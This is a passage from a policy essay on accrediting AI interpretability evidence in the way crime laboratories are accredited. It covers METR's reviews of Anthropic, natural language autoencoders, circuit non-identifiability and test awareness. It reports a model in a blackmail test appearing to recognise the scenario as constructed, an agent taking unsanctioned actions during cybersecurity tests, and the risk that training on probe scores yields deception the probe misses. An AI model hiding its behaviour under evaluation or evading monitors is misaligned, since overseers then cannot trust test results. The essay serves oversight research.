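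*Daubert* puts the least direct pressure on laboratories. A judge considers the "existence and maintenance of standards" along with other signs of reliability, such as testing and error rates, and can admit an expert whose field has no standard. Morrison and colleagues warned that a vacuous standard may also satisfy the judge. The standards factor could matter if an expert in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system testified about what the model had represented internally. But most interpretability claims support decisions about releasing a model, and judges don't review those decisions.

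A rule like the one in Texas would be the easiest to adapt. A regulator that receives safety reports could disregard any interpretability claim from a team without accreditation for that kind of claim. The incentive to get accredited would be weaker than in Texas, because a prosecutor often cannot convict without laboratory evidence, while a developer may be able to make its case with ordinary tests alone. The rule could also lead developers to stop publishing interpretability results. The regulator should therefore require developers to disclose unaccredited findings that suggest danger, and disregard only those offered as reassurance.

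### What METR could see at Anthropic

Without such a rule, outside review of a developer depends largely on what the developer agrees to show. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic illustrate how much the conclusions depend on access.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the company's August risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing.

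Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

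Jurkovic and colleagues could therefore judge whether the evidence in the report supported the conclusion, but not whether Anthropic had described the evidence correctly. A reviewer in that position can read what the company's analysts concluded from a model's activations but cannot repeat their work. An ISO/IEC 17025 assessor would choose a transcript, ask for the probe or features behind its score, and watch an analyst repeat the reading.

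Even a limited review can catch mistakes. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about the risk of AI automating research, with access to some non-public material. It found the report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no." METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It said the report's own evidence was inadequate.

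Anthropic improved access in the fall by bringing six METR employees into its offices and giving them company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This led to a more specific finding. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

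Readers could not check most of the reasoning in a companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Crime laboratory accreditors also keep many case files confidential, so secrecy alone does not disqualify a review, but it does make the reviewer's independence more important.

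Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough for this role. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objected that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

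METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that METR doesn't simply approve whatever it reviews. The criticism is weaker evidence about what would happen if a finding threatened an expensive release, because none of these reviews disputed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. ANAB could withdraw the Washington laboratory's accreditation without the laboratory's consent, but METR has no comparable power over Anthropic.

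### Who could accredit interpretability work

Accreditation of AI testing is at an early stage and does not yet extend to interpretability. Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI systems, as Anthropic was in January 2025. An auditor checks, for example, that the company has assigned responsibilities and assessed risks, but the certificate does not show that any particular test gives correct answers. A software testing laboratory can seek accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, but no accreditation body has a program for probes, SAEs or circuits. Developers therefore choose evaluators by their own criteria. Anthropic looks for expertise and independence, and works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

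A developer's interpretability team is the natural candidate for the accredited laboratory because it has the model's weights and does most of the interpretability work, but it cannot also be the assessor. Anthropic's August risk report included a review by its own model, Claude. The review may have improved the text, but it was not independent.

Outside evaluators could serve as second laboratories that repeat a sample of the developer's readings. They would need accreditation too, as the badly configured cybersecurity tests show. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that access is not enough without expert evaluators and repeatable tests, EconoTimes reported. Outside evaluators can also work with several competitors at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

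Government institutes have no product to sell and can handle secret material, so they are well placed to build reference models and run proficiency tests. They should be inspected too. Britain's AI Security Institute had to report an incident in which an agent took unsanctioned actions during the institute's cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5.

Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities designate assessment bodies, called notified bodies, which must be independent of the companies they assess. But the Act lets providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance and requires an outside body mainly for certain biometric systems. For the most capable general-purpose models, a more promising route is the European Commission's power to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, whom it could require to be accredited.

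The accreditor should neither build interpretability tools nor sell evaluations. An existing accreditation body could start with a single scope, such as probes that flag lies by one developer's models, and hire a few interpretability researchers with no shares in any developer. Developers should pay into a common fund, so none can threaten to take its fees to a more lenient accreditor. The accreditor would publish each team's scope and any suspension, and would have the same right as METR to disclose that a company had redacted something important. If a developer refused to show assessors the files behind a claim, the accreditor would remove that kind of claim from the team's scope.

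## Differences in pace and in the thing examined

Accreditors assess laboratories against written methods, which forensic committees take years to write. Interpretability tools can change several times in that period. A neural network also differs from a fingerprint because several explanations may fit one behavior and a model may react to being tested. Interpretability does have the advantage that anyone with a model's weights can repeat an experiment exactly.

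### How long a forensic standard takes

OSAC gave its draft standard for training fiber examiners a 2022 number. ASTM's published version reached the Registry on September 1, 2026, at least three years and eight months later. On the same day, OSAC replaced two other documents that had 2022 numbers.

A guide to recovering trace evidence took less time. OSAC's *Forensic Science Standards Library* shows that OSAC first listed its own version on January 3, 2024, and replaced it with ASTM's version 29 months later, on June 2, 2026. But OSAC's version had a 2023 number, so laboratories had a text they could use within about a year.

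Published standards can also stay in place for years. In September 2026 the Registry still listed the 2018 version of a guide to examining paint with infrared light, although ASTM had just revised it. Some documents change faster, such as the list of forensic terms that ASTM updates at least twice a year.

Peter Valentin, a member of OSAC's bloodstain subcommittee, defended the slow pace in A&E's *How Updating Forensic Science Standards Will Improve the Criminal Justice System* (2022). He said members were still revising documents that had existed in 2015, but needed the time to get them right. Slow work does not guarantee a good result, since OSAC had drafted the two bloodstain standards that Morrison and colleagues called vacuous.

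Anthropic's models changed a great deal over the same period. In 2024 its researchers were studying features in Claude 3 Sonnet. By June 2026, when ASTM's trace evidence guide reached the Registry, they had published work on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The company released Claude Mythos 5.2 five months later.

Interpretability tools also change quickly. Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts them, announced new or improved tools in five posts between June and November. The Jacobian Lens appeared there in July, and an improved version followed in October. A protocol written at OSAC's pace would be published long after the version it described. This matters less for a rule such as "measure the error rate on hidden examples," which applies to any tool.

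### Natural language autoencoders as a test case

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published on May 7, 2026, shows which kinds of rule would still apply after a new tool appears. One copy of a model describes activations in words, and a second copy turns the words back into activations. Neither copy can do this at first, so the researchers trained both on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of many short texts before rewarding them for close reconstruction.

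The usual score is the share of the variation in activations that the second copy recovers:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. Anthropic's NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The tool has already helped find a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions kept referring to a user whose first language was Russian, even before anything in the question suggested this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

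But the descriptions contain many false details. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records may name a source the text never mentions. The researchers recommend looking for themes that recur across neighboring words and checking any conclusion with another method.

Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that the score cannot show whether a description is true. Suppose a description first links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry," then adds that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The second copy may be able to rebuild the activation from the first half alone, so replacing the second half with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might barely change the score.

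An intervention is a better test. When a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Texas becomes active before it answers "Austin." Researchers replaced that feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento." If the feature had not represented the state, replacing it would probably not have changed the answer to "Sacramento."

The experiments in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* support the objection. An outside team trained two natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for a small open model, one from ordinary summaries and one from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The first scored 0.70 and the second 0.68, although 99.3 percent of the second NLA's claims were implausible. Training did, however, remove some irrelevant material. When the team added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting summary,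 that sentence disappeared from the NLA's descriptions within 100 training steps.

The team's partial explanation for the high score is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that part of a description accounts for most of its success in rebuilding the activation. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word scored 0.67.

A standard for training SAEs would not have helped with this tool. A general rule that developers must test the claim itself, and not just the score used in training, would have applied from the first day, as would a rule requiring a baseline with the same information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model reading only the original text would probably do well on their main accuracy tests, so those tests do not show that reading activations adds anything.

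### When several explanations fit

A fingerprint has one true source, even if no examiner can identify it, but a network's behavior may have many explanations that pass every test researchers currently use. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call this non-identifiability, a term from statistics for cases in which the data cannot single out one answer.

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, a rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own.

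They then looked for logical steps that fitted the activity of each circuit's neurons. A simplified case shows why there can be more than one answer. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs. The analyst has to decide how much activity counts as "on":

| Inputs | Activity | "On" above 0.5 | "On" above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | Off | Off |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | On | Off |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | On | Off |
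| 1 and 1 | 2 | On | On |

With the lower threshold, the neuron detects whether either input is 1, and with the higher one, whether both are. Both readings fit the neuron's activity perfectly. In the real experiment, each circuit had an average of 536 readings, for a total of about 45,500 across all circuits.

The team wrote down two procedures for computing XOR, changed individual steps in each, and made the corresponding changes in the network. It found 159 ways to map the procedures onto the network so that the outputs always agreed. Both procedures had such mappings, so the interventions did not show which one the network used.

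Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and nobody can check every circuit in a large network. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to larger models, but argue that anyone who expects it to disappear at scale should show why.

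They also point out that an explanation can be useful without being unique, which is the best reply to their own argument. Two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, so engineers can use either. Similarly, if two circuits both correctly predict when a model will refuse a request, a regulator who only needs the prediction doesn't have to choose between them.

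This reply does not help when the explanations make different predictions. The circuits in Mahale's study shared few connections, and they also got different examples right. Uniqueness also matters if a developer says it has removed a dangerous behavior by disabling the circuit responsible, because another circuit may be able to produce the same behavior.

How serious the problem is therefore depends on the claim. "This probe flags 80 percent of the model's lies" can be checked against a single right answer, provided that someone knows which statements are lies. "The model detects lies in these six components" may be only one of many right answers. A standard could allow the second kind of claim only if the report states a use for it, such as predicting the effect of removing the components, and tests it for that use. The report should describe "a circuit that produces this behavior" rather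 than "the circuit."

### When a model recognizes the test

A burglar can wear gloves to avoid leaving fingerprints, but examining a print does not change it. A language model, however, may behave differently if its input looks like a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the institute's tests, a recent model often considered that it might be under evaluation.

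A model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its answer. In one Anthropic test of whether a model will resort to blackmail, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to retire it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's descriptions included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." If that reading is right, the result is weak evidence of how the model would act in a real situation.

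Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the tool indirectly. They compared transcripts from tests with transcripts from ordinary use, rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and altered the model's activations to make it more or less aware of being tested. The tool's readings moved in the expected direction each time.

Their scoring rule could have produced many false alarms. They took 50 random points in each transcript and counted the whole transcript as aware if the description of any one point referred to a test. If each description had an independent 1 percent chance of mistakenly referring to a test, about 40 percent of transcripts would count as aware. The actual false alarm rate seems much lower, because the tool flagged only two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal programming work, and both were conversations about designing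 evaluations.

Šekrst and Geld raise a harder problem. Test prompts tend to look artificial, so a tool that detects artificial wording would give the same pattern of results as one that detects a model's belief that it is being tested. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by running the tool on real requests that look like benchmark questions and on tests built from ordinary requests. Until they do, a cautious researcher would report that the tool detects a difference between tests and ordinary use, and that this difference may reflect the model's awareness.

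Test awareness can also make the validation of other tools less reliable. A deception probe that detects 80 percent of lies in a test may detect a higher or lower share in ordinary use if the model's activations differ when it recognizes a test. Houston's laboratory could discard the roughly 6 percent of blind tests that its analysts recognized. If a model recognized most of its tests, discarding them would leave few results, and those might come from unusually easy or strange examples.

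If a developer used a deception probe's score to decide which answers to reward during training, the model could become more honest, or it could continue to deceive in a way that the probe does not detect. The score would improve in both cases. A standard should therefore require developers to disclose every tool whose readings influenced training, and to check the finished model with at least one tool that they did not use in training. This protection would be incomplete, because two tools may rely on the same signal.

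The hardest difference from forensic science to address with better documentation is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. An analyst can document a test perfectly without knowing whether the model would behave the same way outside it. The forensic principle of blind testing still applies, but it has to cover the model as well as the analyst. Developers could take test material from ordinary use, with users' permission, and report how often the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested.

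### Exact repetition and limited access

Forensic examiners often have only one chance to test a piece of evidence, because a chemical or DNA test may use up part of the sample. They can copy an image of a fingerprint, but an examiner who has already judged it may remember the answer. Interpretability researchers can copy a model as often as they like, change one component and leave everything else the same. This let Mahale run thousands of analyses of the same model and task.

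Repeating an analysis exactly requires the same random seed as well as the weights, because an NLA chooses its words partly at random and may otherwise describe the same activation differently each time. An exact repetition also repeats any mistakes in the original, so it can show that a report matches the analysis behind it, but checking whether the analysis was sound requires a different test.

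Sharing code makes such tests much easier. Anthropic released its training code for NLAs, along with finished NLAs for several open models. The team behind the Carthage experiment used the code to train its own NLAs for one of those models, Qwen2.5-7B, with a fifth of the data. The team's ordinary version scored 0.70, compared with 0.75 for Anthropic's, so the team had a working tool before it began changing the starting summaries.

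The team could not do the same for Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic keeps the weights private. Anthropic's version for Opus was also more accurate than the team's. About 64 percent of its claims about a text's theme were true, but only 24 percent of its claims about specific details were. By the team's own scoring, only 7.6 percent of all claims from its ordinary NLA were plausible. The serious weakness that outsiders found in the small model's tool may therefore be milder in the tool Anthropic uses for safety reviews, but outsiders cannot check this.

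A developer could solve part of this problem without releasing its model's weights. An outside team would send its code, the developer would run it on the private model, and an assessor would watch and confirm that the developer returned all the results. This would be slower than open access and would need security checks on the code. But it would let the outside team choose the experiment, which replicating the developer's own analysis does not.

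### Whether to standardize now

The case for waiting is strongest for detailed technical rules. Before SAEBench, a committee might well have required developers to judge SAEs by reconstruction accuracy, which SAEBench found to be an unreliable guide to practical usefulness. Developers would then have had a reason to keep optimizing for reconstruction accuracy until the committee revised the rule.

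A weak standard could also make a developer's poor evidence look official to a regulator. Critics of the bloodstain standards feared a similar effect in court. Researchers who expect the field to change may ignore the rules, or spend time complying with requirements that nobody can justify.

Lan and colleagues agree that free experimentation suits a new field, but think interpretability has enough experience to begin. To the objection about pace, they reply that some general methods last. Researchers have kept using techniques such as replacing activations and searching for circuits even as the software changed, much as good programming habits outlast particular tools.

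Another reason not to wait for interpretability to mature is that developers already use its results in reviews that influence whether they release a model. Forensic examiners testified for decades before anyone measured how often they were wrong, and by then courts had convicted many people partly on that testimony.

A standards body should standardize different parts of an interpretability protocol at different times. It could adopt rules now about keeping records, reporting failed analyses, hiding test answers from analysts and measuring error rates, because these rules do not depend on a particular tool. It should wait before fixing which layers analysts read or how they select features, unless a developer wants to rely on a particular tool for a safety claim. In that case, a protocol for that tool and model is worth writing even if it lasts only six months.

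### Lighter alternatives to a forensic standard

Other fields have improved the quality of evidence without a system as elaborate as OSAC's. Lan and colleagues point to MIAME, a set of minimum reporting rules for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. They also cite GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. They propose guidelines that the interpretability community would revise continuously.

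| Approach | What it controls | Effect of a new tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules, as in MIAME | What researchers disclose | Most items still apply | A poor method can comply |
| Evidence grading, as in GRADE | How much confidence a claim receives | The grades still apply, but raters must learn about the tool | Results depend on the raters' judgment |
| Continuously revised guidelines | How researchers do the work | Contributors can respond immediately | Compliance is hard to define |
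| OSAC-style standards | What a laboratory should do | A revision may take years | The text may be out of date |

MIAME would be the easiest to copy. It calls for raw and processed data and descriptions of the samples, experimental design and methods. An interpretability equivalent could require the exact model version, the inputs, the code, the random seeds, the raw readings and every setting the researchers tried. For a private model, the developer could give the full record to an assessor and publish a shorter one. These rules would let others find errors, but a team could comply by fully documenting a useless probe.

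GRADE would do more to help a regulator decide what to believe. Its raters grade evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They lower the rating if, for example, the studies disagree, are too small, or tested something different from what the reader needs to know.

Suppose a developer reports that a probe detects spontaneous lies. The developer tested the probe only on lies it had instructed the model to tell, used 25 examples, and found that four of ten equally reasonable versions of the probe supported the claim. A rater who started at "high" and took off one level for each of these problems would end at "very low." The developer could still use the probe to look for suspicious answers, but a regulator should give almost no weight to the probe finding no lies.

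The ratings would stay meaningful as tools changed, because small samples and indirect tests are problems for any tool. But while medical raters can often draw on many studies by different groups, an interpretability rater may have only one, from the company that wants to release the model. The raters would need to be independent, and the system should not let a single study by a developer earn the top rating.

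Continuously revised guidelines would suit the technical details best. For example, if outsiders found that an NLA could score well with false descriptions, they could immediately propose a test for that fault on the public platform that Lan and colleagues want. But a developer could choose whichever version of the guidelines suited it, or its employees could dominate the debate.

A standards body could prevent the first problem by publishing a dated edition of the guidelines twice a year, as often as ASTM updates its forensic terms. Each safety report would name the edition it followed. A small panel, on which developers did not hold a majority, could approve each edition and publish an urgent correction when someone found a serious fault. Each technical rule should also expire after a year unless the panel renews it, so that protocols for abandoned tools lapse without anyone having to withdraw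 them.
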